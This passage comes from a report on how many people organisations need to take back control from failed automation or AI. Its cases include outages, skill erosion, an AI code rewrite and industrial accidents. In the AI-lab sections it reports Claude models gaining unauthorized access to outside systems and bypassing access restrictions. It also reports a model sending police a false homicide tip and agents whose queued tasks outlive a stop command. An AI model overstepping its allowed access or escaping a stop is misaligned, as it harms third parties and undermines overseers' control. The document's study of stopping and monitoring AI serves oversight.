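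The repair was simple, but many computers had drives encrypted with BitLocker, a Windows security feature, and could require a recovery key first. Microsoft's *New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices* describes a tool that automated the repair, although someone might still have to type in the key. Companies can store these keys in Active Directory, which CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Active Directory* (2024) gives as one place to look. If the server that runs Active Directory has crashed and its own drive is encrypted, staff need that server's recovery key before they can retrieve the keys stored on it.

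*BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* (Miller, 2024) found that organizations that hadn't planned for this faced an expensive hands-on recovery. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 crashed machines, and each takes ten minutes to repair. Forty technicians could finish in about 21 hours. If finding and typing the recovery key adds ten minutes per machine, the company needs 80 technicians to finish in the same time. If a printed list of keys cuts the extra time to two minutes, it needs 48.

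Six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that over 97% of its Windows sensors were back online, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT*.

### Amazon's automation could not repair itself

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage in October 2025 that began at 11:48 pm on the 19th and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces it to automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Several copies of a program apply address plans. One copy fell far behind and replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, deleted that old plan and left the service with no addresses. The automation could not correct this, so engineers had to fix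 it by hand.

Engineers identified the source of the problem in 50 minutes. But some of the tools they needed for the repair relied on the affected database, as did other AWS systems. They got key tools working by 1:15 am and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Many customers could not sign in to manage their own systems until 1:25 am. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data service, had a similar login problem worldwide unless they used separate local accounts.

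Another failure locked customers out of the AWS support site. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond properly. But the system returned invalid data that the site treated as genuine, so the site blocked legitimate users. A bypass that works only when an AI stops responding could lock people out in the same way.

The outage continued after engineers repaired the database. The system that launches new virtual servers had such a long queue that jobs timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several fixes. At 4:14 am, 109 minutes after the database repair, they began limiting new work and restarting machines, which cleared the queues in another 74 minutes. A practised procedure might have saved much of the 109 minutes.

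AWS later switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Presumably people or simpler tools did its work in the meantime.

### What a take-back team needs to get in

Together, the four cases support a short list of things to provide before a failure.

| Access | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Credentials that work when the main login system is down | Maersk took nine days to restore its directory. Redshift's local accounts kept working. Many machines hit by the CrowdStrike update needed recovery keys. |
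| Physical keys to buildings, server rooms and equipment | Facebook's engineers lost time getting into data centres and working on the routers. |
| Communications that don't use the failed network | Maersk's staff relied on personal phones and a handwritten list of numbers. |
| Procedures and repair tools that work offline | Maersk lost the index of its backups. AWS had to repair its own tools first and had no procedure for one stage. |
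| Authority to act without approval | Maersk's security chief shut down the network before calling the chief executive. |

The evidence for authority is the weakest because it rests mainly on one executive's recollection eight years later. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which also suggests that plants need to settle this in advance. A plant could name the positions with authority to stop the AI and tell the people in them that they don't need to call anyone first.

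Whether a phone or an app still works depends on what has failed. WhatsApp helped Maersk recover in 2017, but it belongs to Facebook and went down in the company's 2021 outage. A site that planned to use WhatsApp would also need a backup, such as radios.

These cases apply most directly where an AI shares systems with its human backup, for example because it manages user accounts or controls the doors. They apply less to an AI that only adjusts two valves while the operators' consoles run separately. A company can measure its own delay by starting a drill with the login server, the office network and the usual phones switched off, and timing how long operators take to make their first adjustment by hand. Once operators have control, they face the same problems of manual running that Hydro and the Irish hospitals had.

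### Stopping work that an AI has already queued

People who have access may still be unable to stop everything an AI has started. An *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may delegate part of a job to other agents or start programs that run in the background. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) explains that those agents and programs can keep running after someone cancels the main task and the screen shows it as cancelled.

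Suppose an agent at a waterworks has scheduled 60 pump and valve changes for the night. At 2 am an operator stops the agent and sets the pumps by hand. If the changes are still scheduled, they will start undoing the operator's work. Finding and cancelling all 60 at two minutes each takes two hours, and somebody has to run the waterworks during that time. If this adds one round-the-clock post to the minimum staffing, the company needs five or six more employees. Software that cancels the scheduled changes would probably be much cheaper.

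AI in Testing Daily describes a stopping sequence by Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti that revokes permission for the whole tree of tasks, cancels the main task, cancels the delegated ones, blocks further changes to stored data, and collects evidence that everything has ended. Blocking changes is especially useful if an agent never receives the stop command or ignores it. Sajjad Khan designed a monitor that runs outside the agent to block its changes, and it adds about a millisecond to each change. The equivalent at a plant would be valve controllers that reject commands from the AI.

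The Amazon outage shows why a single check at the start of a task isn't enough. The delayed program confirmed that its plan was the newest before it began, but that check was out of date by the time the program replaced a newer plan with its own. An agent that looked for a stop command only when it started a task could also act on an outdated check.

Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, wants network operators to limit what an agent can do without a person's approval. Such a limit reduces the damage if the stop command fails. To test the command, a site could give an agent harmless tasks, have it delegate some and schedule others for later, then press stop. Staff should watch the equipment itself until after the last scheduled time, because the agent's status screen may be wrong.

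Cancelling every task at once can also be dangerous. If an agent has closed one valve and is about to open another, an immediate stop leaves both closed. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which tasks should stop at once, which should finish and which should be reversed. The NRC requires that reactor operators be able to start a shutdown from wherever they are, but that is simpler to arrange because a reactor has a defined shutdown sequence. An agent's unfinished tasks may be different every night, so the operator also needs a list of them.

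### The price of emergency access

Every emergency login gives intruders another way in. NotPetya spread through Maersk partly by stealing the credentials of an administrator who had logged in to an infected server the day before, according to Idaho National Laboratory. An emergency account that can override everything and stays active all year would be at least as useful to an attacker. Keeping its password anywhere the AI can read it would also be a bad idea.

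Facebook thought the daily protection from its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but the same delay would be too long for a waterworks whose tank overflows in 40 minutes.

One compromise is a sealed credential, such as a password kept in a safe in a tamper-evident envelope. The company changes the password after anyone opens the envelope. Staff have to test these passwords regularly, because an expired one is useless. The seal also doesn't stop a dishonest employee from using the password before anyone notices.

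Split keys deal with that problem by requiring several people to act together. Suppose five people each know the emergency password, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it or having it stolen. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 10%. If each instead holds a part of the key and any two parts open the system, the chance that enough parts are exposed for an intruder to get in is about 0.4%.

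Requiring two holders instead of one raises the risk of a lockout. If each holder has a 70% chance of being reachable in time, at least one of the five will be available 99.8% of the time, but at least two will be available only 97% of the time. If there are only two holders and both are needed, they will both be available 49% of the time. These numbers are invented and, like the earlier ones for on-call staff, are calculated as if the holders' problems were independent.

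A plant can avoid relying on people at home by keeping two key holders on site at all times. Filling those two posts takes about 11 trusted employees, at 5.5 per post. The key holders can be operators who are already on shift, but then the staffing analysis has to include the time they spend fetching and using the key. In a control room with two people, nobody would be watching the process while both went to the safe.

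At the waterworks in the earlier example, setting a pump takes 25 of the 40 available minutes. If two people need 20 minutes to open the safe and log in, the tank overflows no matter how many operators are waiting. The company would have to keep the credential within reach of the console or install hand controls that need no password, like those on the Ukrainian circuit breakers. It would have to protect those controls with locks and fences.

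## Taking back AI labs and companies whose work is done by AI

People who have every password and key can still fail to take back an operation if they don't know what the software was doing. This is hard to find out in an office, because there are no valves or pumps to look at. The closest documented case is a Finnish company that gave up an automated accounting system. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied the company soon afterwards.

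### An accounting team without its software

The company, an IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees, had used the system for more than ten years to account for its fixed assets. Finnish rules let a company record an asset's loss of value in its accounts but claim it for tax later, so the two sets of figures can differ. The system kept them consistent and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting package that left most of these calculations to the accountants, who typically used a spreadsheet.

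The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, two of whom worked for the software's supplier. The evidence about lost skill comes from two accountants and their manager, the only employees who had used both systems.

One of the accountants had done the work by hand before the software arrived and had since lost some of the skill, and the other had never learned it. The software included a guide to its own calculations, but they rarely opened it. They also learned little from seminars on new tax rules, since they knew the supplier would build the changes into the software. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the results, so nothing prompted them to look more closely.

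When the company chose features for the new package, the accountants could not list everything they needed, because the old software had done some steps without their knowledge. The company left out one function, calling it a "luxury feature". Months later the balance sheet didn't add up, and the accountants discovered that nobody had been allocating the differences between the two sets of figures. According to the paper, this had gone on for two years, though one accountant remembered noticing after one. The Canadian method for calculating a staffing floor starts from a list of tasks, and this team would have left a necessary task off it.

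To relearn the work, the accountants read the regulations, copied the old system's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their results against past records, which they could still open. They worked out problems together and wrote manuals. The company sent them on courses and paid the old supplier to help with the hardest cases. One accountant had previously done a little fixed-asset work alongside her other duties, but now spent most of her time on it. If an AI did 40 such tasks, and each would take half of one person's time, the company would need 20 more people to take them back. Its current timesheets would not show that need.

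These accountants had advantages that people taking over from a failed AI may lack. Their company had planned the change, the supplier was still in business, and the old records were reliable enough to check against. The software also followed published tax rules, whereas an AI that decides which customers get credit may not follow any written rule.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) concluded that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skill is eroding. Managers therefore can't rely on asking staff whether they could cope without the software. They would have to test this, for example by having staff complete one month's accounts without it.

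People who take over may also have to correct what the AI left behind. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI neither restores the skill it displaced nor cleans up the records it distorted. The paper is mainly conceptual, but one of its cases allows a rough estimate of the work involved. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. If each family's case took ten hours to review, the reviews alone would occupy about 160 people for a year. The inquiry also blamed the authority's own conduct, so the algorithm did not create all of this work.

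### Code that AI has written

Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun's creator, Sumner, supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and other copies of Claude reviewed every line.

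Nobody could have read Bun's new code as fast as Claude wrote it. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, so an engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need about 2,600 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

Sumner argues that his team doesn't have to start from nothing. Claude translated the code piece by piece, so anyone who understood the old version should understand the new one. The samples he prints side by side look very alike. He also wrote the first version of Bun himself, before AI could help, and the new version passes the old one's tests, which make over a million checks. He works for the company whose AI did the translation, but his argument is good, and Bun may be among the easiest AI-written systems to take back.

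Still, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust leaves out of the finished program a line that Zig would have kept, which broke part of a tool for web developers. An engineer who knew only the old code could easily miss such a fault. The new code will also become less like the old, because the team plans to rework it into a style more natural to Rust. A company whose AI writes a system from scratch has no older version to compare it with.

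The number of people a company needs to maintain such code without AI depends on which of the three aims of take-back it chooses. To reach a safe state, the company could stop releasing updates and go back to the last version it trusts, which might take one or two engineers with the right access.

In a reversion mode, a company could fix only crashes and security holes, by hand. Suppose 50 urgent faults arrive each month and each takes an engineer 16 hours without AI. That is 800 hours of work, which needs about six engineers. But the engineers must also know the code they repair. Sumner split Bun into roughly 100 packages. If an engineer can know ten packages well, and the company wants two people who know each one, it needs at least 20 engineers, although there is only enough repair work for six. A company could replace these invented figures with its own by giving engineers faults that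 its AI has already fixed, without showing them the solutions, and timing their repairs without AI.

People probably can't restore full output. Sumner estimates that three engineers with full knowledge of the code would have needed about a year to translate Bun. Doing the same work in 11 days would take about 100 such engineers, even if they could divide it perfectly.

A company could test some of this without planning anything, by recording how many urgent faults its engineers fixed on a day when their AI coding service was down and how long each one took. But an outage of a few hours would be weak evidence, because engineers can put off hard problems until the service returns. A planned week without AI would be more informative, especially for programmers who learned their job with it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users fell furthest behind on finding faults.

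Bun and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also depend on each other. Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, and since June Claude Code has run on the translated version. A serious fault in Bun could therefore disable the tool its engineers would normally use to repair it. Amazon's engineers had a similar problem in 2025, when their repair tools relied on the database that had failed. Bun's engineers could probably go back to an older copy of Claude Code if someone had kept one and Anthropic's servers still accepted it.

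### Stopping an AI lab and taking over its work

Besides writing code, an AI lab's models may run experiments, check other models and answer customers. Stopping this work requires a few people with the authority to do so and emergency credentials that the AI can't access. Taking it over means doing at least some of it without the AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives examples for each of the main functions that people would need to perform.

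| Function | What Anthropic did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt agents and training runs | Paused cybersecurity tests, and paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks |
| Hold credentials | Cut the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or model weights (the files that make up a trained model) |
| Restore trusted versions | Discarded three days of training on one model and resumed from an earlier copy |
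| Review code | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them |
| Evaluate models | Restarted its cybersecurity tests after adding a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person |
| Keep customers served | Paused most new features and moved product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |

The report gives a headcount only for the engineers in the last row, roughly 150 people. Their effort began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If the engineers stayed for two months, they put in about 25 person-years of work. The headcount shows how many people Anthropic could spare when it postponed new products. It is a poor guide to the minimum number needed, because the engineers were strengthening the company's defences and presumably still had Claude to help them. The report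 gives no numbers for the people who halt training, hold credentials, restore models, review code or run evaluations.

It does describe a shortage of human review. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated checks flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide about each one, and problems began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. During the month-long freeze the company flagged over 10% of the tasks it was using. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This all happened while the AI was working, so a lab that had to review more by hand would probably run short of reviewers much sooner.

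There can also be too much material for people to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models did) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. If people had spent five minutes on each, the review would have taken about 770,000 hours, or a year's work for 480 full-time employees.

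A lab that no longer trusted its AI would lose this reviewer just when it had the most to review. Staff could read a random sample instead. Six people could read about 3,000 transcripts in a week, and if they found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was bad. But if each of the four incidents had left a single transcript among the 9.2 million, the sample would have had about a 0.1% chance of including even one of them. The lab could also have another company's model read the transcripts, if it was willing to share them and had arranged this beforehand.

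Even with Claude, an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic discovered the incident in August, after finding the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. A lab that wants to restore a trusted version of a model has to know when the trouble began, and for about seven months Anthropic did not know that a January model had been involved.

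### Ten weeks to find a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases. In some, Claude ran commands on an outside server through a flaw in the server's software, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

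In one case, Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

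Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on 8 October, according to its own report. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has taken some tests offline and dropped others. So the company could stop an activity across all its evaluations once it decided to. In July, however, nobody knew there was anything to stop, so giving more people the authority to stop it would have made no difference. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all of the cases in testing, which may shorten the delay if the next case resembles these.

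Late detection also increases the number of people a take-back needs. Suppose AI agents at a lab make 500 code changes a day and turn out to have been unreliable. If staff find out after one day, checking the changes at half an hour each takes 250 hours, or about a week's work for six people. If they find out after 72 days, they have 36,000 changes to check, which would take 11 people a full year. Turning the agents off prevents new changes but leaves the old ones in place, and some of those may already be in the software that customers use.

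Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said the disclosures underlined the need for independent checks on AI companies. The January incident partly supports that view, since it came to light while Anthropic was preparing for an outside review. Outside reviewers could supply some of the extra people, but they would need access to the records and time to learn the lab's systems, as the companies that helped Irish hospitals did.

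### Whether a lab needs fewer people than a hospital

A hospital has to keep treating patients when its computers fail, but a lab can postpone its research. If a lab halts a training run for a month, it loses money and perhaps its lead over a competitor. On this view, a lab needs only enough people to stop everything safely and keep it stopped. Filling two posts around the clock would take about 11 employees, at 5.5 per post.

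Anthropic's record in 2026 supports the argument on research. It kept some training tasks switched off for weeks, froze changes to others for a month and discarded three days of training. None of this required people to take over the AI's research. A lab should still count its security staff in the minimum number of people it needs, because a paused model is as valuable to a thief as a running one. In April, Anthropic made a company-wide effort to improve its defences, partly because it thought its new model would attract well-resourced attackers.

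But these pauses affected tests, training and new features, and none took a released model away from customers. The argument is much weaker if the fault is in a model that people already rely on. Suppose 200 hospitals use a lab's model to write up patients' notes, and without it each needs five more people on every shift. Two people at the lab can turn the model off, but the lab's floor looks small only because it leaves out the people its customers then need. The hospitals would have to fill 1,000 extra posts, which would take about 5,500 employees if they need cover day and night.

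The lab could avoid this by switching the hospitals to an older model that it still trusts. Staff would then have to run that model's servers, deal with breakdowns and answer customers, possibly without their usual AI tools. If this takes six posts, the lab needs about 33 employees to fill them, three times as many as for stopping alone. Anthropic also uses AI to screen the inputs and outputs of its released models and to block dangerous requests. If staff stopped trusting that screening too, they would have to restrict the service to a few essential customers or close it, because they could not read every conversation themselves.

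A hospital might also keep a contract with a second lab, much as the Irish radiotherapy service sent its most urgent patients to private clinics. That works if the second lab doesn't share the fault and has enough computing power for the extra customers. It might not have enough if hundreds of organizations named it as their backup.

A lab whose models do little besides research and casual chat can therefore reasonably plan for a small minimum staff. A lab that serves hospitals or water companies has to ask them how long they could manage without the model, as the Australian guide tells utilities to ask their critical customers. If a hospital says two hours, the lab needs enough people on every shift to restore a trusted version within two hours, and it should time them doing it with their AI tools switched off.

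## How cost pressure lowers staffing minimums

Even a company that knows how many people it needs may decide not to pay for them. Suppose a plant keeps four posts only so that people can take over if its AI fails. At 5.5 employees per post and $150,000 per employee, the posts cost $3.3 million a year. Without them, the plant would have a serious failure about once every 20 years, costing the company $40 million each time. The posts save the company an average of $2 million a year, less than they cost. But if each failure costs society as a whole $200 million, the posts save society $10 million a year. By cutting them, the company gains $1.3 million a year and society loses $6.7 million.

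These figures are invented, but the gap is so wide that even large errors in them would not close it. For society, the posts would still be worth their cost if they prevented only about a third of the failures. The company would want to keep them only if a failure cost it more than $66 million.

The cut is more tempting because the savings are likely to come before any failure. A manager who removes the posts and leaves after five years will have saved $16.5 million, with a 77% chance that no failure happens in that time.

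Companies can lower a staffing minimum by removing posts, merging two roles, canceling drills, waiving a requirement, relying on someone by phone instead of on site, or no longer taking on trainees. Most of these changes attract little attention. An oil refinery in Texas made several of them in the years before it exploded.

### One operator for three units at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a distillation column for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), published by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how the refinery had come to have so few people at the controls.

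In 1994 the previous owner, Amoco, compared its staffing with an industry benchmark and calculated that matching the average of the best-performing quarter of the industry would save $22–33 million and require cutting 18% of the staff at Texas City and a refinery in Indiana. The remaining crews would be large enough for normal operations, but would have nobody to spare for absences or emergency shutdowns. Benchmarks like this can reduce staffing across an industry, because each company that cuts its crews lowers the benchmark for the others, even if none of them has tested the smaller crew in an emergency.

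BP took over in 1999 and told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. It merged two console operators' posts into one, and in 2001 it gave that operator a third unit to run. BP's assessment was that running all three took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when the units were running steadily. The CSB cites a study in which operators' workload more than doubled during a process upset. Doubling 10.5 hours gives one operator 21 hours of work in a 12-hour shift.

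BP's internal reviews had recommended a second console operator for startups. Managers provided one only for certain steps, and on the day of the accident the operator had little help. The supervisor who knew the unit had left for a family emergency, and two technicians who knew it were working elsewhere on the site. The supervisor phoned shortly after 1 pm, about 15 minutes before the explosion, and suggested a way to relieve the pressure. Nobody on the call mentioned that the column might be too full. Experts on the phone depend on what the people on site have noticed, so they are a poor substitute for someone who can look at the screens.

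Between 1998 and 2004 BP also halved the budget of the department that trained the refinery's staff and reduced its trainers from 28 to eight. Fire drills were among the things cut in 1999 to save money. The 2001 review had recommended either a simulator or regular sessions in which crews talked through emergencies. Company records listed such a programme, but audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence of it.

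Understaffing was only one of the causes. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the level gauge read about 8 feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet. A backup alarm had failed, and the control system showed the flows into and out of the column on separate screens. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. A second operator would have seen the same false level, but might have had time to compare the two flows. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had put close to the unit, so moving the trailers would probably have saved them whatever the crew size.

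The CSB concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and pressure to produce had weakened safety at the refinery. BP disputed that its budget cuts had made the refinery less safe, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*.

The incentive calculation can't fully explain the missing operator. The CSB puts the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion. If BP bore most of that, a full-time second post at $825,000 a year would have paid for itself by preventing one such accident in 1,800 years. The managers probably underestimated the chance of an accident. They relied on the rate of personal injuries, and in July 2004 the site reported its "best ever" rate to a senior executive. Managers of an AI-run plant could make the same mistake if they judged risk by how rarely the AI stops.

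Texas City is a fairly close parallel for a plant run by AI, because its operator also supervised an automated process from a distance. BP merged operator posts there even though the remaining operator would be busy for nearly 90% of a normal shift. The pressure to cut may be even greater where an AI does the work, because an operator who is busy for 20% of a shift looks much easier to do without.

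### Smaller crews in the US Navy

In 2001 the US Navy began reducing the crews of its surface ships to save money, under an initiative called "optimal manning". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Navy had no analysis to support the cuts. According to *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), GAO's testimony to the Senate, the Navy was spending $0.6 million a year less on personnel for the average destroyer in 2015 than before the initiative, but $9.3 million a year more on maintenance.

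GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) notes that longer deployments and other factors also raised maintenance costs, and that its analysis did not separate their effects from those of smaller crews. But if smaller crews caused even 7% of the increase in destroyers' maintenance costs, they cancelled out the savings from cutting crews. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the initiative had harmed its ships' readiness, and it began to restore the crews. Four years later, a Navy study still found sailors on duty 108 hours a week, when the Navy's standard allowed 81.

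In the summer of 2017, separate collisions involving the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* killed 17 sailors. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) states that crew shortages contributed to the collisions. The *Fitzgerald* had gone for some time without quartermasters, who specialize in navigation, according to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021).

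The *McCain* is a harder case because it had plenty of people on the bridge. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* counts a full team of 14, including the captain. But some of those steering had come from other ships and had no training on the *McCain*'s system. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blames weak Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Its finding on the cause does not mention crew numbers.

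GAO and NTSB may both be right. A fleet short of people borrows them from other ships and has less time to train them, so a shortage can leave a bridge fully staffed by people who don't know the equipment. The steering system was also in a backup manual mode that let control pass from one station to another by accident, and the crew thought they had lost steering. In AI terms, they were in a reversion mode they had not mastered, and more people would not have helped much.

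Certification should have revealed the problem. By June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, including some for seamanship, up from 7% in January 2015. The crews' schedules contained no dedicated training time. Letting ships sail on expired certificates has the same effect as granting a waiver, but nobody has to justify it. By contrast, a US railroad has to submit a risk assessment if it wants to run a train with one person instead of two.

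The Navy's experience applies only partly to AI. Sailors do a lot of physical maintenance, so a ship deteriorates faster with a smaller crew. That would not happen in an office where AI handles the paperwork. The effect on training probably applies more closely.

### Two positions and one controller

A control room can have enough people and still operate below its staffing minimum. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on the night of 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. One controller was covering two separate positions, one for the airport's own traffic and one for helicopters passing through.

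NTSB found that enough people were on duty for the supervisor to fill both positions, although the tower was below its staffing target at the time. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and harmed his awareness of the traffic. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft. Ninety seconds before the collision he had twelve. With separate positions, he would have had seven airplanes while a colleague took five helicopters. He had planned to ask for help if two more helicopters arrived. The tower's procedures and training documents gave controllers no guidance on when to ask.

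Workload was one of several causes. The NTSB also blamed the authorities' failure to act on known risks around the helicopter routes, the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. Nothing in its findings suggests that anyone combined the positions that night to save money. Counting the people in the tower would not have revealed the problem. An AI-run site therefore needs a rule for when to split merged roles, such as a maximum number of machines per person, so that an overloaded operator doesn't have to decide.

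In August 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration moved to fire two air traffic controllers after a fatal crash at LaGuardia airport in New York. *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) reports that the case has opened a wider argument about staffing and safety.

### A reduction made in the open

Bruce Power, which runs two nuclear stations in Ontario, wanted fewer maintenance workers on rotating shifts. *Implementing Maintenance Complement Changes and Experience with Regulatory Guide G-323*, by Berntson and Budau (2009), who worked for the company, describes how it pursued this change from 2006. Its stated reasons were mainly non-financial. Shift work damages people's health, and they make more mistakes at night. In one study the paper cites, people performed worse on their first night shift than with a blood alcohol level of 0.10%, which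 is above the legal driving limit in many countries.

Some of the maintenance workers also had emergency duties, so the company had to reassign those duties to other people. It mapped every role that would move and interviewed the people who held those roles. It then checked that nobody would end up with conflicting tasks. Maintenance workers talked through every emergency procedure that assigned them a task. Finally, observers at three locations watched drills of a loss-of-coolant accident. The drills included a repair in the field and a contaminated casualty.

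The drills revealed no significant problem with the smaller staff. One team set off faster than before because its new base outside the plant had fewer security checks.

Bruce Power had gone through the Canadian guide on minimum staffing line by line and believed that it met every relevant part. The regulator's specialists held that the company had not met the guide as a whole, and some follow-up work was still open in 2009. The specialists may have had good reason to be cautious. Bruce Power drilled the loss-of-coolant accident because it considered this the most demanding emergency. Pickering's planners had long assumed the same, until they found in their own analysis that responding to an earthquake took more people.

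Berntson and Budau don't give the number of posts before and after, so the case doesn't show how far a company can safely cut staff. But the company had to explain who would take over each task, and someone outside it could disagree. At Texas City the objections came from inside the company, and managers could ignore them.

### When fewer people may be the better choice

Some staffing cuts are right for society as well as for the company. If the AI in the opening example were so reliable that the plant would fail less than once in 60 years without the four posts, keeping those posts would cost more than it saved. Dropping the flight engineer from airliners seems to have been such a cut. Automation can also prevent accidents that tired people cause.

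Money for a second operator may also do more good if spent on safety equipment. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the Texas City vent stack to a flare, which would have burned escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. The column also lacked automatic protection against overfilling. Either the flare or this protection might have prevented the explosion, even with the same exhausted operator at the console. A company that has to choose between a flare and a second operator who is idle most of the year could reasonably choose the flare.

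BP bought neither, and from 1998 to 1999 the refinery cut its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45%, in the same round of savings that reduced its staff. If a company tells a regulator that a smaller crew will free money for better protection, the regulator should therefore ask for that protection to be in place before the crew is cut.

The reliability argument is also hard to verify, because a long run without failures may be luck. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 60 years, a company would need about 180 years of operation without a failure. Ten similar plants could accumulate that record in 18 years, but only if the AI stayed the same throughout. A company can test a smaller crew much sooner by running a drill.

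### Fewer people learning the work

Cutting trainees lowers a staffing minimum slowly, because every post stays filled for years. Suppose a plant has 55 employees and loses 2.2 a year to retirement and other jobs. If it stops hiring for five years, it has 44 left. If it then resumes hiring and new employees need three years to qualify, the number of qualified staff falls to about 37 before the first of them can take a post. At 5.5 employees per post, the plant can then fill fewer than seven of its original ten posts, even without dismissing anyone.

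Evidence from 2026 on whether AI is already reducing entry-level jobs is mixed. Stanford's Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Students may be responding to such news. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%.

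But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November. Young people's hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains at least part of the Canadian decline. A weak labour market less easily explains the Stanford figure, because that figure compares exposed young workers with their peers. Still, the two countries may differ, and the studies may measure exposure differently. The enrolment figures show what students chose to study, and their choice could be a mistake if employers need them after all.

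These findings justify concern about software companies and AI labs, but they provide little evidence about control rooms, where the immediate problem is often finding recruits. *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Hauptman, 2025) cites an estimate that the energy sector wants to hire more than 200,000 people within three years.

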